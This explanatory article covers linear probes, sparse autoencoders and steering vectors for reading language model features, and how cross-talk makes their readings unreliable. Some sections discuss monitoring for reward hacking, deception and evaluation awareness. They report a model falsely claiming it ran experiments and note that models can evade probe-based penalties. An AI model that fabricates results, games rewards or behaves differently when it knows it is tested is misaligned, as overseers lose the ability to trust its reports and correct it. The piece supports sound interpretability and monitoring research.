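# Reading language model features with linear probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, and how reliable linear readout is

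## Features, directions and cross-talk

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, every layer produces a vector of d numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096; in Google's smaller Gemma-2-2B, it is 2,304. These numbers come without labels. Researchers in interpretability, the study of such networks' inner workings, try to find out which properties of the text the numbers encode, such as whether it is in French or mentions a dog. They call these properties features.

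Many of the field's methods rely on the inner product. To compute it, a researcher takes a direction in the d-dimensional space, which is another list of d numbers, multiplies it with the activation entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result measures how far the activation points along that direction, and the researcher treats it as an estimate of the feature. The direction may come from a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rebuilds each activation out of a few learned directions), or it may be a steering vector (a direction added to activations to change a model's behaviour). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews uses that range from monitoring a model for one concept to steering and editing it, all of which depend on the estimate being accurate.

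The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered several definitions and used one in which a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular. Studying readouts requires only a looser definition, in which a feature is a property of the input with a number attached, for example 1 if the text is in French and 0 if it isn't. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make that number depend only on the text, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it.

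### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a direction can represent a feature such as French goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier networks assigned to single words. In 2013 researchers found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near the vector for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. The pattern was inconsistent. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

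Elhage and colleagues popularised the modern name and the modern form of the idea. For one activation h, it is

h = f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2 + … + f_m a_m + r

Here f_i is the value of feature i on this input, and a_i is its writing direction, the direction in which h moves when the feature is present. The number of features is m, and the residual r is whatever the sum leaves out. The features may be complicated functions of the text, since only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear.

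The residual is substantial in practice. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders that rebuild each activation from 64 directions. In the middle layers of the models they studied, a single direction carries 70% to 99.9% of the variance because of a few enormous values. The autoencoders rebuilt that part almost perfectly but missed between 12% and 33% of the remaining variance. In one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the usual score was 99.96% of variance explained, even though a third of the variance outside the dominant direction was missing. A better training recipe cut Qwen's gap by about a third, so some of the error came from how the autoencoder was trained, but much of the gap remained.

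Some features don't fit the sum if each gets only one direction. Lee and colleagues' examples include days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle, and numbers in addition problems, which lie along a spiral. They also describe a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes for black and white stones were 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" were 99% accurate. The activations were linear only for the second description of the board, so Lee and colleagues want every claim that a feature is linear to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. They counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A substantial fraction of the work they reviewed assumes the hypothesis without testing it, and uses it to justify linear tools.

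### What a projection picks up

Grant the sum, and suppose someone wants the value of feature i back. They choose a reading direction b_i and take its inner product with h. Inner products distribute over sums, so the result splits into separate pieces:

b_i · h = f_i (b_i · a_i) + [the sum over all j other than i of f_j (b_i · a_j)] + b_i · r

The term containing f_i is the signal. Scaling b_i so that b_i · a_i equals 1 makes the signal equal to the feature's value. The sum in square brackets is cross-talk, which many papers call interference. Every other active feature adds its value multiplied by the overlap between its writing direction and the reading direction b_i. The last term is the part of the residual that lies along b_i.

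Suppose the reading direction for "is in French" has an overlap of 0.2 with the writing direction for "mentions Paris". An English sentence about Paris then gets a French reading of 0.2 instead of 0. If the overlap is −0.2, a French sentence about Paris gets a reading of 0.8 instead of 1. Neither error is detectable from the reading alone, because cross-talk and a weakly active French feature can both produce a reading of 0.2.

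A feature's reading direction can differ from its writing direction, and often should. For example, suppose two features with strengths f1 and f2 have writing directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose overlap is 0.6. Projecting onto (1, 0) gives f1 + 0.6 f2, so the second feature badly contaminates the reading of the first. Projecting onto (1, −0.75) gives f1 alone, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that reading and writing directions are different mathematical objects that only look alike in computer memory. If a matrix A re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, writing directions change by A, while reading directions must change by the inverse transpose of A to keep the readings the same.

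### More features than dimensions

The readout vector (1, −0.75) removes the cross-talk between the two features because the plane has as many dimensions as there are features. When features outnumber dimensions, this method can't remove cross-talk for every feature.

At most d nonzero directions in d dimensions can be mutually perpendicular. If a weighted sum of mutually perpendicular nonzero vectors is zero, taking its inner product with any one of them leaves only that vector's weight times its squared length, so every weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space can contain at most d linearly independent vectors. When m is greater than d, some writing directions must overlap. No choice of reading directions can remove all the cross-talk either, because the m-by-m table of products b_i · a_j would have to be the identity matrix, which has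 rank m, and a table built from d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d.

Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Superposition is workable only because the features' directions don't have to overlap much. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Shi and colleagues give the classical lower limit on overlap. For m directions of length one in d dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least (m − d) / (d(m − 1)). For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this allows a typical overlap as small as about 0.016.

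Whether an overlap of 0.016 is harmless depends on how many features are active at once, a number usually written k. If every overlap has this size and a random sign, and every active feature has the value 1, then with all million features active, the cross-talk on one reading would typically be around 16, against a signal of 1. With 100 active, it would be around 0.16, which is small enough to tolerate. This is why sparsity, the condition that only a few features are active on any one input, matters so much. But if the 100 overlaps all had the same sign, the cross-talk would add up to 1.6 and exceed the signal. How wide a layer must be depends heavily on whether cross-talk has to stay low even in this worst case.

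Cross-talk affects present and absent features slightly differently. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, notes that an absent feature's reading includes cross-talk from all k active features, which can cause a false alarm, while a present feature's reading includes cross-talk from the other k − 1, which may lower it enough to cause a miss. A threshold can correctly separate present from absent features on a given input when the highest reading among absent features is below the lowest among present ones.

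Elhage and colleagues thought language was sparse in this sense because most tokens, for example, don't refer to Martin Luther King. Current tools are built on this assumption. For *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million directions and aimed for 10 to 150 active directions per token. These numbers are design settings, so they don't measure how many features the model has or uses per token. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the model's hypothetical features.

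Elhage and colleagues found direct evidence that small networks exploit sparsity. They trained one to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. The output stage included a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over from these toy networks to real ones.

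Real features also occur together, which changes the effect of cross-talk. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on records of which words occur together in stretches of Wikipedia text. The learned directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so a December passage raised the reading for Christmas. This helps on ordinary text, where the two words tend to appear together, but not on a text about Christmas in July, an example from Vompa.

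### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Elhage and colleagues gave several reasons to expect linear representations, including that they "make features 'linearly accessible.'" A neuron in the next layer computes an inner product and then applies a simple nonlinear function, so it needs only one step to pick out a feature that lies along a direction. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that when features are in superposition, projecting onto a direction leads to interference, which the model must tolerate or filter. Even so, Garg and colleagues report that researchers have often treated linear representation and linear accessibility as equivalent.

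Linear representation is the claim that the activation h is a sum of writing directions weighted by feature values. Linear accessibility is a separate claim about recovering those values from h. Garg and colleagues define a feature as linearly accessible if there is one fixed reading direction b_i for which b_i · h stays within a stated error of the feature's value f_i on every input in a stated set. Linear representation implies linear accessibility when the writing directions are linearly independent and there is no residual, as in the earlier example of two features in a plane, but it does not under superposition.

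Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that when there are more unknown feature values than measured numbers, infinitely many combinations of features produce the same activation, and linear algebra alone can't determine which is correct. Knowing that only a few features are active can narrow these to one combination, but finding it generally takes a nonlinear procedure. Garg and colleagues proved that a fixed linear reader needs a wider layer to do the same job as the number of active features, k, grows.

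### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition fits on one line, and it already separates the two claims. Elhage and colleagues used it as a toy model, and Shi and colleagues worked out what different readers can get from it. Let two features be independent, each with the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Store both in a single number,

h = f1 − f2

The writing directions are 1 and −1, the representation is perfectly linear, and there is no residual.

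The best linear estimate of f1 from h is a constant plus a multiple of h. The variance of f1 is p(1 − p). The variance of h is 2p(1 − p), because the variances of independent quantities add, and the covariance of f1 with h is p(1 − p). The best multiple is the covariance divided by the variance of h, which is 1/2, so the estimate is p + h/2. Its R², the share of f1's variance that it explains, is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, which is 1/2 whatever p is.

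Now use the same number differently. Declare feature 1 present if h is above 1/2, and feature 2 present if h is below −1/2. With p at 1%, feature 1 fares like this:

| Active features | Probability | h | Best linear estimate of f1 | Threshold on h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0.01 | absent (right) |
| Feature 1 only | 0.99% | 1 | 0.51 | present (right) |
| Feature 2 only | 0.99% | −1 | −0.49 | absent (right) |
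| Both | 0.01% | 0 | 0.01 | absent (wrong) |

The threshold is wrong on one input in ten thousand. If its output is treated as an estimate of f1, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99. The linear estimate is −0.49 when feature 2 appears alone, entirely because of cross-talk, and it registers feature 1 at only about half its true value. Making the features rarer doesn't improve the linear estimate's R², because the variance of f1 shrinks in proportion to the squared error.

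The threshold does better only because the features are rare. Above p = 1/3, its R² drops below one half and the linear estimate is better. Rarity also explains why a network might store both features this way. Storing feature 1 alone and always guessing "absent" for feature 2 gives a total expected squared error of p, while storing both and using thresholds gives 2p², which is less whenever p is below one half. Shi and colleagues warn that a linear probe's low score on a real model does not show that the feature is missing from the activation.

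### Three features in a plane

Collisions become rarer with a little more room, but they still happen. For example, three writing directions of length one can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. Trained toy networks settle into this triangular arrangement. Each feature can be read with its own writing direction.

If only feature 1 is active, with value t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so recovery is exact. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. A threshold at 1/4 still classifies all three features correctly, but the readings for the two active features are half their true values. Classification can fail when the values are unequal. If feature 1 has value 1 and feature 2 has value 0.3, the second reading is −0.2, so feature 2 is wrongly classified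 as inactive.

If all three are active with value 1, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active. No method, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish the two cases from the activation. For independent on-or-off features that are each active with probability p, all three are active with probability p³, or one input in a million at p = 1%. By comparison, the best linear estimate explains two-thirds of each feature's variance.

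### Readable by which standard

At p = 1%, whether feature 1 counts as readable from h = f1 − f2 depends on the measure. People who build detectors often report AUROC, the probability that a random input with the feature scores higher than a random input without it, counting ties as half. Here it is 0.995, close to perfect. The linear estimate has an R² of 0.5. Garg and colleagues require a small error on every allowed input. If both features may be active together, no decoder, linear or nonlinear, can guarantee an error below one half, because h is the same when both features are active as when neither is, so the decoder must give the same answer in both cases.

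The results depend on the inputs as much as on the measure used. If the two features never occur together, the threshold makes no errors, but the linear estimate still explains only about half the variance. If they always occur together, h is zero on every input, so the detector that scored 0.995 never fires.

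## How features are read in practice

In a toy example, the person who sets it up chooses the writing directions and can calculate good reading directions from them. Nobody knows the full set of writing directions in a trained language model, so researchers estimate reading directions from data. They use labelled text for probes, unlabelled text for sparse autoencoders, and usually pairs of opposite instructions for steering vectors.

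Most of these methods read the residual stream, the vector that each token carries from layer to layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how every block adds its output to this vector. At the end, the model performs its own linear readout by taking the inner product of the final vector with one direction for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Training directly rewards the accuracy of this readout, but not the accuracy of a researcher's readout of French or deception from a layer halfway through the network.

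### Linear probes

A linear probe starts from a named property and labelled examples. To build one for French, a researcher collects French and non-French passages, runs them through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a direction b and a constant c. The most common fit is logistic regression, which estimates

P(French) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b · h + c))

Fitting adjusts b and c to give the correct labels as high a probability as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe reads h by taking its dot product with b. The score, b · h + c, is the natural logarithm of the odds that the passage is French, so a score of 4 means odds of about 55 to 1. The score measures the probe's confidence, not how French the passage is. The researcher then uses fresh examples to pick a threshold, based on how many false alarms are tolerable.

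A simpler method skips the fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the French passages, subtracts the average of the others, and uses the difference as the reading direction. If activations are sums of writing directions and feature i is either 0 or 1, this difference of means equals

a_i + [the sum over all j other than i of (the gap in feature j's average value between the two groups) × a_j] + the gap in the average residual

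The method recovers the writing direction a_i when every other feature is equally common in both groups. If another feature is more common in one group, the result also includes some of that feature's direction.

The earlier pair of features had writing directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). With balanced data, the difference of means for feature 1 is (1, 0), the same reader that picked up 0.6 of feature 2. If feature 2 is instead present in 50% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones, the difference of means becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.24, 0.32). Its inner product is 1.24 with feature 1's direction and 1.00 with feature 2's, so the contamination rises from 60% to 81% of the signal.

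Logistic regression can do better here because it can tilt its direction towards (1, −0.75), which cancels feature 2. But it learns to do this only if feature 2 varies independently enough of the label in the training data. If a feature never appears there, training doesn't adjust the direction to cancel it. Anyone using either kind of probe is therefore assuming that features missing from the training set will contribute little cross-talk later.

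A probe scores one activation, but the decision usually concerns a whole passage. Some researchers read only the last token, because its activation can include information from everything before it. Others average the scores over all tokens or take the highest. Averaging the activations before scoring gives the same result as averaging the scores if the score is linear, but not if it passes through a logistic function. Averaging dilutes a brief signal: a feature with the value 1 on 5 tokens out of 1,000 adds only 0.005 to the mean. The maximum keeps that signal at full strength, but it also keeps the worst cross-talk in the passage. If every token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a passage of 1,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of at least one. Real tokens aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but a threshold chosen on single tokens can't be assumed to work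 for passages.

Companies use probes to flag misuse in live traffic, and researchers have also begun to train models on the readings. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. At each step of a model's response, a reader (a linear probe, a projection onto a difference of means, or a learned dictionary's value for one direction) turns the activation into a score for an unwanted concept. The training procedure combines the scores over the response, as a sum, a mean or a maximum, and subtracts the resulting penalty from the reward. Whether it uses the mean or the maximum affects how easily the model can evade the reader.

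In an experiment on harmful output, Fel and his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire computed a training reward by applying a difference-of-means direction to activations from a frozen copy of the original model. At the same level of usefulness, this produced less harmful models than probes that the team kept updating during training. When cross-talk causes a false alarm in a reward, the model learns to avoid something harmless, while a false alarm in a monitor wastes a reviewer's time.

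### Three readings of one sparse autoencoder latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Researchers train it on activations from a large amount of ordinary text, in a way that rewards accurate reconstruction and limits how many latents are active. Each latent i ends up with an encoder direction u_i, a constant c_i, and a decoder column w_i, which is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. From these, people take at least three different numbers, and often call all of them the feature's activation:

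- The encoder score is u_i · h + c_i.
- The latent value is what remains of that score after the network's thresholding step. In the design called JumpReLU, it equals the score if the score is above a learned threshold and zero otherwise.
- The decoder projection is w_i · h. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine.

The difference can be large even for a perfect autoencoder. Suppose one has learned the two features above exactly. Latent 1 has the decoder column (1, 0), the encoder direction (1, −0.75), no constant and a threshold of 0.5. It then gives these readings:

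| Features on the input | Encoder score | Latent value | Decoder projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 1 at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Feature 2 at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Feature 1 at 0.3 and feature 2 at 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The encoder score is right every time. The latent value misses the weak feature because filtering out small amounts of cross-talk removes it too. The decoder projection is three times too high in the last row, because w_i is a writing direction and wasn't trained to cancel cross-talk. The cosine can't distinguish a weak feature from a strong one when no other feature is present. Dividing by the activation's length still has some justification, since modern models rescale the vector before each block reads it, as Ferrando and colleagues explain.

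Which number to use depends on the task. To label a latent, researchers gather the texts on which its value is highest and ask a person or another language model what they have in common. The label therefore describes the latent value, and mostly its high values. Using the same label for a decoder projection assumes that it fits there too. The encoder score is useful for ranking inputs because the latent value is exactly zero on most of them, which leaves them tied. A natural way to compare a latent with a probe or a steering vector is to take the cosine between that vector and the latent's decoder column.

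Interpretability researchers have been unsure whether a feature's "true" direction is the encoder direction, which reads it, or the decoder column, which writes it. Garg and colleagues show that clean readings only require each writing direction to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' reading directions. Two writing directions may be highly correlated, and so may two reading directions. A high cosine between two decoder columns is therefore weak evidence of cross-talk between the two latents' encoder scores.

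Autoencoder designs also differ in how they threshold scores, which affects what a zero means. In ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, a latent's value depends only on its own encoder score. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, so a score of 0.3 may be kept on one input and set to zero on another where more latents scored higher. Other features can therefore affect a latent's value even if their directions don't overlap with its encoder direction. Older autoencoders were penalised for large latent values, and Shi and colleagues describe how that penalty biased the values downward. The later Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is, which removed the overall bias in the main settings its developers tested.

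These encoders all apply a single linear map followed by a simple nonlinear step, so they rely on low cross-talk. The usual defence, which Shi and colleagues trace to the early SAE literature, is that the model's next layer reads features in much the same way, so it probably can't use a feature that takes an iterative search to recover. This argument is reasonable, but the early work did not test it.

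### What people do with the latents

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing published with its release, gives an example. Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training (the later stages of training, which shape its behaviour), at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, reports that the SAE's latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Another summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated pipeline that selected latents for reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring), deception, awareness of being tested, and distress, then periodically sampled and checked transcripts from training.

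The pipeline flagged transcripts with a 99th-percentile rule. Such a rule is sensible for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but it doesn't reliably count the deceptive ones. If the percentile comes from the same pool of transcripts, about 1% of them will exceed it no matter how often the model deceives people.

SAEs have also helped explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI gave the same prompts to a model before and after such fine-tuning. They passed both sets of activations through one SAE, ranked the latents by how much their average value had risen, and then steered the model with the top candidates to see which affected its behaviour. A latent for a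 "toxic persona" had the strongest effect.

Comparing two versions of a model cancels some errors. For example, cross-talk from the prompt format drops out of the difference if it affects a latent equally in both versions. But fine-tuning changes many features together, and any that overlap with a latent's encoder direction can raise its average even if its own feature has not changed. Fine-tuning may also move the writing directions, while the SAE keeps reading along the old ones. So the ranking works best as a shortlist, and the steering tests provide the evidence.

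Social scientists can also use SAEs to find patterns they hadn't thought of. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text embeddings, each a single vector summarising a whole text. They selected latents that predicted an outcome of interest, such as which of two headlines got more clicks, and had a language model describe each one in words. Each description is a hypothesis that people or models can check by labelling new texts, without the SAE. Cross-talk matters less here because this check can reject a bad hypothesis that came from a misleading latent.

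### Steering vectors as monitors

Researchers usually build a steering vector to change a model's behaviour, but the same vector can also do a reading. Persona vectors, introduced by Chen, Arditi and colleagues in *Persona Vectors* (2025), are the best-known example, and their construction needs only a description of a character trait in ordinary language:

1. A language model takes the description, for example of sycophancy, and writes pairs of opposite instructions (flatter the user, don't flatter the user) along with questions likely to bring the trait out.
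2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait.
3. The researchers average the residual-stream activations over the tokens of each answer.
4. They subtract the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it, at each layer, and choose a layer where steering works well.

The result is a difference of means, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. It differs from an ordinary probe in its data. Both sides use the same questions, so most features related to the topic cancel. But the instructions differ, so the vector may also include other things that change when a model follows an instruction to flatter, such as enthusiasm or longer answers.

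To monitor the trait, a researcher projects new activations onto the vector. Chen and colleagues did this at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the projection predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait. Much of the correlation came from differences between types of prompt. It was weaker among prompts of the same type, so the projection is better at detecting when a prompt obviously encourages sycophancy than at detecting a slight change. A developer can also compare a model's average projection before and after fine-tuning. If the average has moved towards the trait, the developer can look for the responsible training data or steer in the opposite direction.

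A raw projection may be far from zero even for a neutral prompt, because activations contain a large component that is nearly the same on every input. The researcher therefore needs a reference set of neutral prompts or has to use only differences between readings. Using a separate vector for each trait can also cause cross-talk, where one trait affects the reading for another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a set of ten vectors, two for each of the Big Five personality dimensions that psychologists use, that can be combined to control several traits at once. Vectors can be added this way without being perpendicular, but reading each trait separately by projection requires either perpendicular vectors or a correction for their overlaps.

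### What the newest system cards read

Awareness of being tested has become one of the most closely watched readings, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built contrastive vectors for this awareness too. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that internal analyses found it in about 29% of audit scenarios. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested without saying so.

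Anthropic has since moved much of this work away from fixed directions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a Claude model used as an investigator and given a natural language autoencoder, which takes one activation and writes a description of it in English. In one case, Mythos 5.1 told a user that its new game strategy had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The autoencoder's descriptions at those tokens referred to a made-up experiment. A description like this can draw on any combination of features in the activation, so it isn't a linear readout, and its successes aren't evidence for linear readout. The descriptions can also be false, because the autoencoder's training rewards them for letting a second network rebuild the activation, not for being true.

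A similar process produced the headline figure for Mythos 5.2, the November 2026 model, which the LessWrong user cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* as 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A transcript counted if it scored 6 or more, which required the readings to connect the model's awareness of being evaluated to something it chose to do. The 43% therefore combines a reading of that awareness with a judgement about whether it influenced the model. cheema objects that the card contains almost nothing on how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

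The uses described so far depend on low cross-talk to different degrees:

| Use | What does the reading | Decision | What cross-talk could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against harmful output (Fel and colleagues) | Difference of means | Which responses earn less reward | Penalise harmless responses |
| Scanning training transcripts (Anthropic) | SAE latents | Which transcripts to investigate | Crowd out the transcripts that matter |
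| Explaining emergent misalignment (Wang and colleagues) | Change in SAE latent values | Which latents to test by steering | Put the wrong latents on the shortlist |
| Generating hypotheses (Movva and colleagues) | SAE latents of text embeddings | Which hypotheses to check | Waste a check |
| Monitoring character traits (Chen and colleagues) | Projection onto a persona vector | Whether to correct a model or its data | Mistake one trait for another |
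| Investigating Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Written descriptions of activations | How far to trust the safety tests | Little through a fixed direction, since there is none |

### From a reading to a claim about the model

"The model represents deception at this layer" can mean several things, and they need different evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. Four of them matter most for readouts:

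- **Information present:** some method, however complicated, predicts the feature better from the activation than without it.
- **Linearly accessible:** a linear reader recovers the feature to a stated accuracy on a stated set of inputs.
- **Direction identified:** the researcher has found the writing direction itself, apart from its sign and length.
- **Used by the model:** changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the way the researcher claims.

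The list runs roughly from weak to strong, but a stronger item doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For instance, a later layer can use a feature that no linear reader recovers accurately.

A probe that works on fresh examples establishes the first claim. It also establishes the second for similar inputs, to the accuracy it reached. Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't establish the third. In the example above, the reading direction (1, −0.75) recovers feature 1 perfectly, but its cosine with feature 1's writing direction is only 0.8. The difference between the mean activations of the two groups is a better candidate for the writing direction if the groups differ only in the feature being studied, but it misses any property that changes the spread of the activations and not their average.

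An SAE's decoder column is also a candidate for a writing direction, but a good reconstruction doesn't confirm that it is one or that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues report that an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction. Braun and colleagues, who found the cluster in 2024, replaced the activations' values along that direction with values from other inputs at every token after the first, and the model's output barely changed. An SAE they trained to preserve the model's output and later activations devoted two latents to the cluster.

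Readable features can also differ in how much they affect a model's predictions. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues restricted probes to a handful of neurons and found single neurons that detected French text in models of several sizes. Switching off one of these neurons raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The larger model probably had other ways to tell that the text was French, so a neuron could detect French well without having much effect on the model's predictions.

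Fel and colleagues aim to stop a model from using certain information without removing that information. A model that screens job applications may register an applicant's gender, as long as the score doesn't depend on it. A model that refuses harmful requests has to recognise harm. In models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, they penalised the influence of a sycophancy direction on the model's preferences between answers. Sycophancy fell, but a newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept of sycophancy in the activations.

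To support the fourth claim, a researcher has to intervene on the model. Shi and colleagues describe an unusually complete attempt by Makelov and colleagues (2025), who studied how GPT-2 small performs a task that other researchers had already mapped. The model has to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For each attribute of the sentence, such as which name comes first, they computed the average activation for each value and subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that value. They then checked that activations rebuilt from these directions preserved the model's answers, that removing the directions destroyed its ability to do the task, and that editing two of them had the same effect as substituting an activation from a different sentence.

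SAEs trained on text from the task came close to the same standard. SAEs trained on general text did worse on all three tests, though less tuning may explain part of the gap. The weaker results matter when a laboratory reads "deception" from a general-purpose SAE, because researchers have no comparable list of known attributes for deception.

Steering is an intervention because it adds a vector to the model's activations. If behaviour changes, that is evidence that the model responds to the vector's direction at the strength used. It doesn't confirm that projecting activations onto that direction accurately measures the trait on ordinary inputs without steering.

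### Control tasks and random baselines

High accuracy can also come from the probe rather than from what the model has learned to represent. In d dimensions, a linear classifier with a constant term can fit any labels on d + 1 points, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a probe trained on 1,000 examples will usually fit even random labels perfectly. Testing on fresh examples exposes this kind of memorising, but not every kind.

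A part-of-speech probe that correctly tags "table" as a noun in a new sentence may only have memorised that word's tag during training. To measure how well a probe can do by memorisation, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe of the same kind on those tags. The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so the second probe can only succeed by memorising which tag goes with which word. The gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task is called selectivity. If the real task gives 95% and the control task 90%, the 95% is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that more flexible, nonlinear probes often did well on both tasks, which is one reason researchers still prefer linear ones.

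The same idea applies to present-day probes, but the unit that gets a random label changes. For example, a deception probe trained on answers to twenty scenarios might learn to recognise the scenarios instead of deception. A suitable control randomly labels each whole scenario as honest or deceptive, trains a probe on those labels, and tests it on new answers to the same twenty scenarios. A more demanding check tests the real probe on scenarios that were not in its training data.

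Another baseline replaces the trained model with an untrained copy, which has the same architecture but random weights. This baseline is surprisingly strong because, as Shi and colleagues note, random networks already make many properties of their input linearly readable. If a probe does equally well on both models, it has still found information in the activations, but training had little to do with it. Comparing the probe with a simple classifier that sees only the words of the text shows whether using activations improves on using the text alone.

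SAEs also need to be compared with baselines. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), reviewed by Shi and colleagues, trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A high score on those evaluations is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

A probe that passes a control can still pick up cross-talk from features that the data left out. For example, a probe for French may beat one trained on random labels by a wide margin and still respond to English sentences about Paris, if the data contained none.

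## The best linear reader and the cross-talk it leaves

Adding English sentences about Paris to the training data would make a French probe respond to them less, but its readings still wouldn't be exact. A linear reader uses only one direction, and choosing it to remove the cross-talk from one feature can let in more noise or more cross-talk from another feature. The best compromise usually differs from the direction in which the activation moves when the feature is present.

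### Cancelling cross-talk amplifies noise

With the writing directions from before, a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0.6, 0.8), reading feature 1 along a1 gives f1 + 0.6 f2, and reading it along b1 = (1, −0.75) gives f1 alone. Suppose each coordinate of the activation also contains independent random noise with standard deviation s. This noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction), so the noise in a reading has standard deviation s times the length of the reading direction. That length is 1 for a1 and √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 for b1, so cancelling the cross-talk makes the noise 25% larger.

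Whether b1 is more accurate than a1 depends on the noise level s and how much feature 2 varies. If feature 2 has variance 1, the cross-talk adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the expected squared error of a1, while the extra length of b1 adds (1.25² − 1)s² = 0.5625s² to its own. These are equal at s = 0.8, so b1 is more accurate when there is less noise than that, and a1 when there is more. If feature 2 is either on or off and appears in 1% of inputs, its variance is only about 0.01. The two errors are then equal at about s = 0.08, so cancelling such a rare feature improves accuracy only when the activations have very little noise.

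The best direction lies somewhere between the two. Write the reader as (1, −t) and let v be the variance of feature 2. The expected squared error is

v(0.6 − 0.8t)² + s²(1 + t²)

which is smallest at t = 0.48v / (0.64v + s²). Without noise, t is 0.75 and the best reader is b1. With v and s² both at 1, t is 0.29 and the reading still contains 0.37 of feature 2. As the noise grows, t approaches zero, and the best reading direction approaches the writing direction.

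### A third feature in the plane

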